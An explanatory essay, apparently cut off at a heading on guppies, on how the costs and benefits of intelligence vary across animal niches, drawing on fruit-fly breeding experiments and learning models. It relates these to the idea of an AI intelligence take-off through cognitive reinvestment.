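# Returns to intelligence across ecological niches and the possibility of an intelligence take-off

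## What returns to intelligence are and why they matter for a take-off

Returns to intelligence are the gains that an organism or machine gets from a further increase in its ability to solve problems by taking in and processing information. For an animal, the gain that ultimately matters is more offspring. Biologists study these returns to explain why brains differ so much between species. People who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are also interested in them, because human evolution is the only known case in which problem-solving ability rose far enough to produce science and technology.

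The ability to learn, plan and handle new problems looks useful to almost any animal, yet most animals get by with little of it. If usefulness were enough for intelligence to evolve, we would expect far more intelligent animals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that there are about 10^19 living insects. A fruit fly has some 100,000 neurons (nerve cells), and many smaller insects may have only a few thousand, while a human has just under 10^11. Human brains grew this large only recently, tripling in size between the australopiths, upright-walking relatives of early humans, and *Homo sapiens*, according to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*. They regard the cause as still unsettled because the increase happened in a single lineage and cannot be repeated. The biologist Dornhaus points out in *Aliens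 Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* that none of the many other large mammals on the African savannah has evolved anything near human intelligence.

### Selection on a costly organ

Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when its carriers leave more young than others do, whether or not the trait helps the species as a whole. A small increase in cognitive ability therefore spreads only where its benefits to an individual's reproduction outweigh its drawbacks, and nothing in the process favours an open-ended increase. Dornhaus gives the example of reed warblers, birds in whose nests cuckoos lay their eggs. Reed warblers can recognise a cuckoo's egg from extremely subtle differences, but they keep feeding a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. This is probably because they recognise the eggs so well that they rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so a warbler that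 could recognise one would gain almost nothing.

The first drawback of a larger brain is its energy use. The human brain makes up 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, compared with 2 to 10% in other vertebrates, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. The share is much higher in children. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy use at roughly 87% in human newborns, 44% at the age of five and 20–25% in adults, compared with about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals. Energy use also rises faster with size in brains than in whole bodies. Across mammals, the brain's energy use rises with its volume to the power of about 0.85, and the whole body's with its volume to the power of 0.75. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical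 and metabolic design*, a brain 100 times larger therefore needs about 50 times the energy, while a body 100 times larger needs about 31 times.

An animal also cannot cut its brain's energy use when food runs short. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, stress that the brain's energy supply has to stay nearly constant and that interruptions generally do lasting harm to brain development and cognitive performance. A species that regularly goes hungry may be unable to maintain a brain that would otherwise benefit it.

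Intelligence also takes time to develop. A young animal has to fuel a growing brain before that brain is much good at finding food. van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem, and they argue that birds and mammals overcome it because parents supply the energy, through eggs, gestation, milk or food brought to the young. Even so, many studies find that larger-brained species take longer to reach adulthood, and young animals master the hardest skills, especially tool use, only after long practice. The longer an animal takes to start breeding, the more likely it is to die without offspring. Shulman and Bostrom infer that intelligence is less valuable in very deadly environments, since a short life leaves little time to benefit from better learning. Learning has disadvantages for adults too. Dornhaus includes the food an animal fails to gather while it explores and the mistakes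 it makes before it knows better.

The balance of these costs and benefits depends on a species' ecological niche, meaning its whole way of life, including its food, predators, competitors, partners and surroundings. Dornhaus compares two kinds of bee. Some solitary cactus bees of the south-western United States feed from a single species of cactus. They have an inborn program for finding and handling its flowers, make very few mistakes and waste no time on anything else. Bumblebees can learn to get food from any type of flower, and even from tunnels and mazes built by scientists, but a naive bumblebee may take quite a while to learn what a flower is. As long as the cactus keeps flowering, a cactus bee would gain almost nothing from the learning ability that a bumblebee depends on. The balance can differ even between species in the same area, because one species' food may never change while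 another's changes all the time.

### From brain to ability, and from ability to offspring

"Returns to intelligence" runs together two quantities that are better kept apart. The cognitive return is the gain in problem-solving ability from more brain tissue (or, for a machine, from more computation or research). The fitness return is the gain in expected reproduction from more problem-solving ability. Write *b* for the amount of brain tissue, *c*(*b*) for the ability it yields, *W*(*c*) for the reproduction that this ability makes possible and *K*(*b*) for the reproduction lost to the brain's costs. Slightly more brain pays when

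*W*′(*c*) × *c*′(*b*) > *K*′(*b*).

Here *c*′ is the cognitive return and *W*′ is the fitness return. Because the two are multiplied, a value near zero for either one stops brain growth, even if the other is large.

The mountain chickadee, a small North American bird, illustrates the difference between cognitive and fitness returns. It lives through the winter on food that it has hidden and must find again. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which birds with better spatial memory were more likely to survive the winter. Spatial memory and the size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in it, also differ between populations with harsher and milder winters, probably for genetic reasons. If someone filled feeders for these birds every day, extra hippocampal tissue would still improve their memory, but better memory would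 hardly improve their survival. The cognitive return would be high and the fitness return low. If instead the winter stayed hard but the hippocampus was already so large that more tissue no longer improved recall, better memory would still greatly improve survival, but extra tissue would not provide it.

Researchers have directly tested whether more able animals leave more offspring by giving individuals cognitive tests and then tracking their survival and reproduction. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 such studies on 26 species, which reported 211 relationships between test performance and a measure of fitness. Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant, 48 were positive and 14 were negative. Studies were more likely to find a relationship with survival than with reproduction. Studies with larger samples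 were less likely to find a significant result, although a real and widespread effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample. Madden, Ellis and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured positive findings.

A benefit from better cognition may not increase lifetime reproduction. Sol and colleagues describe great tits in which females that solved a test problem laid larger clutches but also deserted their nests more often, so there was little or no net selection on problem-solving. Male New Zealand robins with better spatial memory raised more young per nesting attempt, but not over the whole season. Pheasant chicks that were slower to unlearn an old association survived better. Better general cognitive performance was associated with higher reproductive success in Australian magpies, but with lower fledging success in another wild bird, studied in *General cognitive performance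 declines with female age*.

Madden and colleagues' review is evidence against the assumption that cleverer individuals routinely outbreed the others, but it doesn't show that cognition is mostly useless to animals. Most of the studies lasted only two or three years, and none measured an animal's total contribution to later generations. There is also reason to expect flat results even where cognition matters enormously, because selection tends to push a trait towards the point where the two sides of the inequality above are equal. At that point, a little more ability brings no net gain, although an animal that lost the ability altogether would die.

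A large brain also doesn't prove that both links were strong in the past. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles discuss a model in which human brain size evolves as a by-product of selection on traits that determine fertility. Dornhaus prefers sexual selection, in which human intelligence grew because it impressed mates, as a peacock's tail does. On her account, intelligence did increase fitness, but not by solving the problems of survival.

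### Measuring intelligence in animals

All of this treats intelligence as a quantity that an animal can have more or less of. Researchers use several proxies for it, and these give conflicting results.

Brain size is the easiest measure to obtain, including from fossils. But *The elephant brain in numbers* reports that an elephant's brain weighs 4.5–5 kg, about three to four times as much as a human's. Large animals also devote more brain tissue to running their bodies. Encephalization is meant to account for this by measuring brain size relative to the size expected for an animal's body. The usual index, the encephalization quotient, is actual brain mass divided by the mass that a curve fitted across species predicts for an animal of that body size. Humans score by far the highest, at around 7–8, compared with around 3 for whales and dolphins and 1.3 for the African elephant.

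Ranking species by encephalization quotient favors humans, which may be part of why it is popular, but it misjudges other animals. An elephant's quotient is about the same as a squirrel's or a camel's, yet Sol and colleagues mention elephants in dry country that dig for water and then cover the holes with leaves, which reduces evaporation. The quotient also fails to predict how capuchin monkeys and gorillas rank in ability, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. It can even rise without any gain in cognition, if a lineage evolves smaller bodies and brain size lags behind. *Why big brains?* cites evidence of such a lag in carnivores, though not in primates.

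Neuron counts avoid the problem with body size and are a closer measure of computing capacity. Within species, however, the evidence that more neurons mean better performance is mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* lists supporting evidence from guppies bred for different brain sizes, no effect in laboratory mice and a moderate effect in humans that differs between the sexes. Honeybees, with just under a million neurons, can generalise and learn concepts. Even where bigger brains predict better performance, some of the tissue may serve sharper senses or finer control of movement. Van Schaik and colleagues still see a clear link between relative brain size and learning across species, and a modest but robust one with general intelligence among humans.

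Performance tests measure intelligence only indirectly, because the experimenter has to infer cognition from behaviour. A bird may fail because it is frightened or not hungry, and an animal that goes round a transparent barrier to reach food may be showing self-control or just earlier learning. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that pheasants' scores on quite similar colour-learning tasks were only weakly related, with three of six correlations significant. Such low correlations could mean that the tasks draw on separate abilities or that the tests are imprecise, and as *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out, nobody knows which is true for most animal tests. Combining many tests into one "general" score is of limited help, because the score changes with the choice of tests.

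Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, question the habit of studying animals through categories taken from human psychology. They prefer to treat each mind as a solution to its own species' problems. This seems right for most comparisons between species such as bees and warblers. It still leaves unexplained why humans can solve an unusually wide range of problems, but it is a reason to check which ability was measured, and how, whenever someone makes a claim about "returns to intelligence".

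### Take-off

A take-off is a period in which intelligence or its effects grow much faster than before because having more intelligence increases the benefit of gaining still more. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen with machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better at it than any human could design an even better machine, and so on. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast this "intelligence explosion" as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional ability comes from using ability to improve itself.

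Yudkowsky illustrates returns to intelligence with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. With *k* below 1, a reaction dies away. The Chicago pile ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The cognitive counterpart of *k* below 1 is a "fizzle". For example, if an amount of work *w* improves a system only by log(*w*), the system can try again with *w* plus the gain from the previous round. Starting from 1,000 units and using natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908 on the first round, 6.915 on the second and 6.915 on the third, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. With *k* far above 1, each round yields much more than the last, and a "hard takeoff" follows.

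No animal can reinvest in this way. Yudkowsky observes that farming, science and computers brought compound growth, but nobody could enlarge their own brain or speed up their neurons. A biological take-off would have to work through the fitness return. Clever animals would change their own niche, for instance what they eat or whom they compete with, so that their cleverer offspring did even better. An AI system that does AI research could work on the cognitive return directly. Evidence about one route is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

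Three questions need separate answers: whether returns to intelligence vary between niches, whether they can rise with intelligence itself, and whether human-level intelligence is typical of planets with life. Returns could vary enormously between niches without rising as intelligence increases, in which case a species entering a favourable niche would evolve a larger brain and then stop. Feedback, where greater intelligence raises the returns to further intelligence, could also be very strong once it begins but require conditions so rare that almost no planet with life ever meets them. The human case cannot settle the last question by itself because of an observation selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolved have observers who can ask the question.

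From the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that since evolution had produced intelligence, engineers could expect to do so too, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that observers can only find themselves where intelligence has evolved, however unlikely that was. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a self-improving AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered whether Carter's selection effect undermines Moravec's argument. A year later Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the take-off debate write down its curve of returns and check it against the historical record, including the evolution of human ancestors.

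## Models of when learning and a larger brain pay

Animals do many things well without learning them, so a curve of returns to intelligence for any species has to start from what its inborn responses already achieve. Eliassen (2009) notes that acquiring information is valuable only when it changes behaviour in a way that increases fitness. A bird that learns which of two bushes has more berries gains nothing if it would have flown to that bush anyway.

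### When learning beats instinct

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that the value of learning depends on how predictable the environment is, both from one generation to the next and within a lifetime.

*On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises Stephens's conclusion that learning has an advantage where events change between generations but are regular within a generation. Natural selection builds inborn behaviour out of what worked for an animal's ancestors. If the same action stays best for thousands of generations, an inborn response can be right from birth, and learning has nothing to improve. If the best action changes between generations, the inborn response will often be wrong, because by the time animals with the right response have multiplied, a different response is right. An animal that learns can use information from its own life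 instead, but only if the best action stays the same long enough for the animal to use what it has learned.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an animal makes 100 choices in its life between red and blue berries. Only one colour is nourishing at any time, and each nourishing berry earns one point. An animal with a fixed instinct always eats the same colour. A learner eats at random for its first ten choices, gets about five right, and then eats only the colour that turned out to be nourishing.

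| The nourishing colour | Average score with instinct | Average score with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same for thousands of generations | 100 | 95 |
| Changes at random between generations, never within one | 50 | 95 |
| Changes at random from one berry to the next | 50 | 50 |

These scores include no penalty for the extra brain tissue that learning needs. With a penalty, the learner also loses in the third world, where the extra tissue brings it no benefit.

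More change favors learning between the first world and the second, but works against it between the second and the third. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, call this a paradox and resolve it by splitting change into components. One way to split it is to write *f* for the chance that the usual best action is best now, and *r* for the chance that the animal's own experience points to the best action. An animal with a fixed habit is right with probability *f*, and one that follows its experience is right with probability *r*. If the drawbacks of learning are equivalent to getting a further fraction *k* of choices wrong, learning is better than a fixed habit only when *r* − *k* > *f*. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, varied how fixed the best action was and how reliable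 experience was over 30 generations of fruit flies, and found that the two together determined whether learning evolved.

### Bees, sticklebacks and the two ways learning fails

The cactus bees feed on a single plant, so they live in something close to the first world, with *f* nearly 1. Bumblebees use many kinds of flower, and Dornhaus points out that this lets them live in a much wider range of environments. No single inborn picture of a flower would work in all of these, but a method that opens one flower usually opens the next of the same kind, so what a bumblebee learns stays useful.

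Bumblebees can learn a method that no inborn program could have specified. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, bees could open a box by pushing either a red or a blue tab. Among those that opened a box more than ten times, the median bee used its preferred method for 84% of openings. Some bees preferred red and others blue, and they showed no sign of switching between their first day of learning and their last day of activity. We would expect such stable individual differences in animals whose flowers vary from place to place but don't change much during a worker's short life.

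Learning fails when experience is a poor guide. Dornhaus describes environments in which the best strategy changes so fast, or the available cues are so unreliable, that animals do better by choosing at random. Sticklebacks, which are small fish, show the effect of unreliable cues. Those that live near lake bottoms are very good at learning landmarks and finding their way, but those in open water have no reliable landmarks and did not evolve this skill.

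How reliable a guide experience is may depend on the animal as well as its niche. Bergman and Feldman discuss a view of learning as building a representation of the environment and using it to predict what comes next. This requires some regularity in the environment and an animal capable of capturing it. If the colour of the nourishing berry followed a complicated cycle, it would look random to an animal that remembered only its last meal, but one with a better memory could predict the next colour.

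These models are hard to apply to a particular species. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, warn that "change" means markedly different things in different models, and that comparisons between living species depend on many assumptions about their evolutionary past that may be impossible to verify. It is easy to start from a clever animal and conclude that its environment must have changed in the way that favours learning.

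### Does the rule survive in more realistic models?

Stephens's argument leaves open how an animal learns. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, tested whether learning would still evolve if it had to work through something like a nervous system. They simulated populations of 1,000 individuals, each with a network of ten artificial neurons that predicted how nourishing a food was from a cue such as its colour. Individuals lived for 500 time steps. They spent the first part of life sampling foods, and after each sample, four connections in the network shifted in proportion to the gap between the predicted and the actual quality. They spent the rest of life choosing among five foods at a time, so each extra sample meant one fewer meal. Individuals that gathered more energy left more offspring, which inherited the network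 their parent was born with, without the changes made by learning.

In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, learning evolved readily, but was less likely to evolve when the environment hardly changed or lives were short. Once it had evolved, the frequency and size of environmental changes had little effect on how long individuals spent learning or how well they performed afterwards. The result supports only half of Stephens's argument, because the simulations kept the environment constant within each lifetime and so did not include an erratic world.

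Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, dispute part of the rule. They accept that learning needs some predictability within a lifetime, but argue that it doesn't need change between generations. Most earlier models compared learners with animals capable of only one genetically fixed action. Real animals are born with many responses, such as fear of predators and a liking for tasty food, which appear only when the right stimulus does. It is harder to explain why an animal should learn when it could be born with more of these responses. Dridi and Lehmann answer that it may face too many challenges to be born with a response to each.

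In their model, an animal has a fixed number of memory slots. Selection decides how many of them, *g*, hold inborn responses, and the rest are free for learned ones. The animal meets *N* different challenges over its life, all equally often in the long run. Its average payoff is

(*g*/*N*) × *C* + (1 − *g*/*N*) × [*p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *U*],

where *C* is the payoff from a correct inborn response, *L* the payoff from a learned response and *U* the payoff from guessing. The chance that a challenge without an inborn response is currently in learned memory is *p*, which falls as inborn responses take up more slots.

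For example, suppose an animal has ten slots, with *C* = 1, *L* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.5. If life contains just ten challenges, an animal with ten inborn responses scores 1. If life contains 1,000 challenges, the same animal has a response for only 1% of them, and its score falls to 0.505. Suppose another animal has ten free slots and finds the current challenge in its memory 80% of the time. It scores 0.82 in either world, which is lower than the first animal's score in the simple world but much higher in the complex one, even if the 1,000 challenges are the same in every generation.

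The animal can reach 80% only if challenges come in batches, so that it meets the same few repeatedly before moving on. When the batches change at almost every step, learned memory is nearly useless. Dridi and Lehmann's model also puts learning at a disadvantage, because inborn responses are always correct, learned ones are never better, and an animal that forgets a challenge has to start again from nothing. Learning evolved anyway, which makes their case that it doesn't need change between generations fairly convincing, at least for animals with many different problems to solve.

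### How much cognition is worth having

Dridi and Lehmann fix the size of the memory and ask how an animal should divide it. The simple model below is about how large the brain should be. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Let *x* be an animal's investment in cognition beyond the minimum it needs to run its body. Suppose that the benefit to its reproduction is *B* ln(1 + *x*), and the cost is *cx*. (Here *c* is the price of a unit of investment, not ability as in the earlier inequality.) *B* describes the niche: it is large when the animal often faces problems that learning can solve and when solving them matters. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since each doubling of 1 + *x* adds the same benefit. The net benefit is

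*B* ln(1 + *x*) − *cx*.

A little more investment adds benefit at the rate *B*/(1 + *x*) and cost at the rate *c*. The first rate falls as *x* grows and the second stays the same, so the best investment is where they are equal:

*x* = *B*/*c* − 1.

If *B* is below *c*, even the first bit of investment takes away more than it adds, so the best investment is zero. The results below are for three niches with *c* = 1.

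| *B* | Best investment *x* | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.05 | 4 | 4.05 |

Better cognition would help an animal in the niche with *B* = 0.8, but not enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Above the threshold, modest differences between niches can produce large differences in brains. For example, *B* is 2.5 times as large in the third niche as in the second, and the best investment is four times as large.

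Lowering *c* has the same effect on investment as a richer niche. If *c* fell to 0.5, the niche with *B* = 0.8 would support an investment of 0.6 instead of none. Parents lower *c* when they feed their young, which fits van Schaik and colleagues' view that parental provisioning made larger brains possible.

The symbol *c* covers several different costs. Dornhaus separates constitutive costs, which an animal bears in full however rarely it uses a skill, from induced costs, such as the energy for firing neurons, which it bears only when it uses the skill. *Nematode mind* lists delayed development, reduced fertility and shortened lifespan among the effects researchers have linked to learning and memory. It also notes that such negative relationships can arise for reasons other than competition for limited resources, so they do not measure *c* directly.

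The results also depend on the shapes of the benefit and cost curves. *Constructing stability*, a 2024 model of learning in noisy niches, emphasises that the exponents in the costs and benefits determine how they trade off, whereas experiments often concentrate on the constants. If the benefit in the example above were *B*√*x* instead of *B* ln(1 + *x*), the best investments in the three niches would be 0.16, 1 and 6.25. The threshold would disappear, because a small enough first investment would always bring more benefit than cost. If the benefit were *Bx*, without diminishing returns, more investment would always be better in any niche with *B* above *c*. The ranking of the niches is fairly robust to the choice of curve, but a finite best investment exists only because benefits eventually grow more slowly than costs.

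### Longer lives

An animal that lives longer can use what it has learned more often, which raises *B*. In the berry example with a new colour each generation, a learner that makes 100 choices ends up 45 points ahead of instinct, while one that makes only 20 ends up 5 points ahead, because practice takes up half its life. In the investment model, if cognition adds 0.5 to *B* for each year of adult life and *c* is still 1, the best investment is 0 for an adult life of 1.6 years, 1 for 4 years and 4 for 10 years.

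This works only if the animal incurs the penalty early and once, for example by growing a brain or maturing late. If an equal penalty recurred every year of life, *c* would rise in step with *B*, and lifespan would not affect the best investment. In the simulations of *The importance of life history and population regulation for the evolution of social learning*, long-lived animals with low fertility learned more on their own and copied others less than short-lived animals with high fertility. Individual learning carried an extra penalty of 5% early in life. Cutting this penalty to 1% removed most of the effect of lifespan, and raising it to 10% increased the effect.

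A short life can also favour better learning. In *Need for speed*, Liedtke and Fromhage (2019) start from the observation that octopuses rival some primates and crows in certain skills, though most live no more than about two years. They simulated foragers with three foods. One needed no learning, and the other two were more valuable but took too long to handle until the animal had practised. Learning speed could evolve, but faster learning reduced reproduction by a larger proportion. The speed that evolved peaked when life was just long enough to master the second food and benefit from it, then fell as lives got longer, because slower learners also had time to master it. It peaked again when life was just long enough to do the same with the third food, then fell again.

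The difference arises partly because Liedtke and Fromhage measure how fast an animal learns rather than how much it eventually knows. It also arises because a fast learner in their model gives up a fixed share of everything it gathers. That loss grows with lifespan, while learning faster adds only a few productive days near the start. In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, too, individuals with shorter lives evolved to have fewer lessons but to change more after each one. In *The coevolution of lifespan and reversible plasticity*, the link between lifespan and flexible traits disappeared in a version of the model where being badly matched to the environment no longer affected adults' risk of death. Longer lives therefore raise the returns to a large early investment in cognition, but not to every kind of cognitive ability. Liedtke and Fromhage still expect long-lived animals to learn faster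 if a longer life brings additional problems to solve.

### Why selection usually stops

In the niche with *B* = 5, going from *x* = 3 to *x* = 4 adds 1.12 to the benefit and 1 to the cost. Going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.91 to the benefit and again 1 to the cost, so an animal at 5 would be cleverer than neighbours at 4 but leave fewer young. Selection therefore pushes a population towards 4 from either side and holds it there.

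In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured fitness as the height of a landscape in which each position is a combination of genes. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, explain how selection moves a population uphill from its current position until its members cluster around a peak. Stabilising selection then removes variants that stray too far from the peak. Chance, mutation and migration between populations can still move the population, but none of them pushes it steadily towards greater intelligence.

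Net benefit changes little near its peak. In the niche with *B* = 5, an animal that invested 3 instead of 4 would have a net benefit only about 3% lower. A difference that small would be hard to detect in field studies like those in Madden and colleagues' review.

Selection can also make a species less intelligent. If the niche changed so that *B* fell from 5 to 2, the best investment would fall from 4 to 1, and selection would remove most of the extra tissue. Dornhaus reports that closely related species may repeatedly gain and lose particular skills. Within one animal's life, a skill and the part of the brain that supports it may also disappear when the skill becomes less useful and return later.

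The investment model has only one peak, but a real landscape can have several, and a population may settle on a low one. This happened in Liedtke and Fromhage's simulations. With seasons of 16 or 118 days, some runs ended with high investment in learning speed and others with low investment, although the conditions were the same. Some foragers skipped any food they couldn't finish handling by the end of the day, so faster learning would have gained them nothing. Others tried difficult foods, which paid off only if they learned fast enough to master them. A forager had to change both its feeding habits and its learning speed to get from the first way of life to the second, and changing only one of them would usually have made it worse off. (In some runs, both types lived side by side.)

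### What the simple model leaves out

The investment model treats *B* as fixed, whatever the animal or its neighbours do. This is reasonable for an animal whose main problem is finding berries, because berries do not become harder to find as the animal gets better at remembering where they are, unless it depletes them. It is much less reasonable when the problem is another animal. Liedtke and Fromhage exclude from their conclusions abilities that animals use to deceive or cooperate with one another, to impress mates, or to compete with other species, for instance as predators or prey. In these cases they expect an arms race, with high investment even in long-lived animals.

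Culture also affects whether learning and a larger brain are worthwhile, because an animal that can learn from others may benefit from a discovery without having to make it, depending on what the others know. Boyd and Richerson (1996) found that the capacities needed for cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations, bring no such benefit while they are rare, because there is no accumulated knowledge to acquire yet. They suggest this may be why these capacities are rare in nature. On Wright's landscape, a population could be on a low peak with a much higher one nearby, and no individual would gain by taking the first step towards it.

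Animals can also change their own niches. Dornhaus notes that biologists treat this "niche construction" as a process driven by the organism. If a population with *x* = 4 began to eat foods that only clever animals could get, and this raised *B* from 5 to 10, the best investment would rise from 4 to 9. Whether brains kept growing after that would depend on how much the next increase in *x* added to *B*.

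## Breeding experiments on the costs and benefits of cognition

The best investment in cognition depends on its benefit *B* and cost *c*, which nobody can measure directly in wild animals. Breeding experiments come closer to measuring them. An experimenter splits one population into several lines, breeds some of them only from the best learners (or, in fish, from those with the largest brains), and after some generations looks for other differences between the lines. The lines share their ancestors and living conditions, so a consistent difference between selected and unselected lines probably results from the selection. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the field correlations that Madden and colleagues reviewed. However, it is mostly evidence about costs, because the experimenter usually decides how much good learning adds to an animal's number of offspring.

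### Fruit flies bred to learn

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations for 51 generations under conditions they expected to favour learning. Female flies could lay their eggs on a jelly made with orange juice or one made with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, which flies find bitter but cannot smell. The experimenters then offered fresh jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from the eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which fruit had been bitter therefore left more offspring. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn taste for one fruit would not have helped for long.

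Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reports that neither the original population nor, later on, the unselected control lines showed detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well. Control flies could reach similar scores with more training, but they lost most of the effect within an hour, while selected flies still showed it after three hours.

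The improvement was fairly general. The selected flies also did better in a test where they smelled an odour while a machine shook their tube, and later chose between that odour and a second one. After repeated training, they remembered the lesson better 24 hours later, although the breeding regime had never required such long memory.

Kawecki offers two possible reasons why wild flies had not already evolved to learn this well. They might have lacked the genetic variation, or better learning might have done them more harm than good. The quick response to selection rules out the first explanation for this task, which leaves the second. A lack of variation could still apply to other tasks, since an attempt to breed flies for the shaking test itself got no response.

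### What the better learners lost

The largest known drawback of selection for learning is that larvae compete less well when food is scarce. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, put eggs from each population into vials with eggs of a white-eyed strain and very little food. Kawecki reports that fewer than half of the larvae survived to adulthood. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the replicate lines showed that inbreeding, which is common in selected lines and can weaken them, did not explain the difference.

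Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from populations selected for learning also lived 15% shorter lives on average than their controls and laid slightly fewer eggs late in life. Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, where flies rarely live long enough to age, and considers the larval cost far more important.

Both trade-offs also appeared when experimenters bred flies for the other trait instead of for learning. Burger and colleagues found that flies from lines bred for long life had almost 40% lower learning ability than controls early in life, though the difference disappeared with age. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), Kolss and Kawecki bred flies on very poor food. Kawecki's review reports that the larvae came to survive better and develop faster, but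 the adults learned less well than controls. These results make it much harder to dismiss the costs as an accident of the lines that Mery and Kawecki bred.

Burger and colleagues found no effect of selection for learning on survival from egg to adult, speed of development or resistance to drying out. *No trade-off between learning ability and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster* (Kolss, Kraaijeveld and colleagues, 2006) found no link between learning ability and resistance to the wasps whose young grow inside fly larvae. The costs may depend on which ability the breeder selects. According to *The quick are the dead*, flies bred for long-term memory became more vulnerable to drying out. It also reports that male worms bred to learn smells better were less active and survived less well, but sired more offspring.

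### The cost of using what they had

All of these are constitutive costs in Dornhaus's sense. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, also looked for an induced cost. After 57 generations of selection, they put 50 males and 50 females from each of five selected and five unselected lines into each of two cages. In one cage, quinine made pineapple bitter on the first day and orange bitter on the second, alternating daily for 24 days, so that the flies had to keep reversing what they had learned. The other cage had no quinine. Flies in both cages got little food overnight.

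About 70% of the flies survived, with no difference between the groups. Without training, egg-laying declined at the same rate in selected and unselected lines. With training, the selected flies laid fewer eggs than their untrained relatives from about day 12. The unselected flies got the same quinine on the same days without this decline, which counts against general stress as the cause.

The five selected lines varied widely around the average. Only two declined significantly, and one showed no sign of a decline. In the last six days, the lines that still learned best had lost the most egg production (a correlation of −0.93), and none of the five maintained both learning and egg production. The correlation is striking, but five lines are a very small sample.

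The reason for the decline is also uncertain. Learning may have used energy and protein that would otherwise have gone into eggs, or flies that had learned to avoid both fruits in turn may have held back their eggs because neither seemed safe. If the second explanation were right, the lines with the most confused memories should have learned worst and laid the fewest eggs. The observed pattern was the opposite, but Mery and Kawecki don't rule this explanation out. Under the first explanation, *c* would apply in any niche where food is short, while under the second it would apply mainly where the right answer keeps reversing.

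### Changing the world instead of choosing the learners

Other experimenters changed the flies' surroundings to see when learning would evolve. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, complain that biologists have little hard evidence about this. Dunlap-Lehtilä's 30-generation experiment supports the form of the rule that selection favors learning when *r* − *k* > *f*. It is weaker evidence about exactly where selection should begin to favor learning, since that depends on *k*, the drawbacks of learning, which an experimenter cannot set directly.

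Her second experiment, reported in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014), tested a model of why animals learn some things more easily than others. It varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever type of cue had been reliable for their population. Selection can evidently improve learning about one type of cue specifically, although Mery and Kawecki's flies improved more broadly. The laboratory kept some of its evolved populations to measure the costs of learning, but lost them when the pandemic closed it, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition*.

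Mates and rivals are also part of a fly's niche. Male fruit flies normally fight over females on rotting fruit. The New York Times (2014) describes an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced flies into monogamy. After a few dozen generations the males had become worse at learning, although nobody had bred them for that. The most likely explanation is that learning had helped males compete for mates, and that it became less useful once they had no rivals. Conversely, Kawecki's review reports that after 21 generations, males from populations in which the sexes mixed for two weeks per generation were better at learning to recognise unreceptive females than males from populations in which they met females for only 18 hours.

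Learning can also change how fast an instinct evolves. Mery and Kawecki bred flies to lay on one particular fruit in every generation, with or without a chance to learn that the other fruit was bitter. The chance to learn slowed the evolution of an inborn preference when the target was orange, which the flies already slightly preferred (57% of eggs), and sped it up when the target was pineapple (40%). Kawecki hypothesizes that learning affects undecided flies most and flies with strong preferences little. It would then make genetic differences in preference harder for selection to act on among flies that already prefer the target fruit, and easier among flies that prefer the other fruit. If he is right, learning sometimes speeds up the evolution of the instinct that makes it less necessary, which would be the reverse of a runaway process.

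### Guppies bred for larger brains

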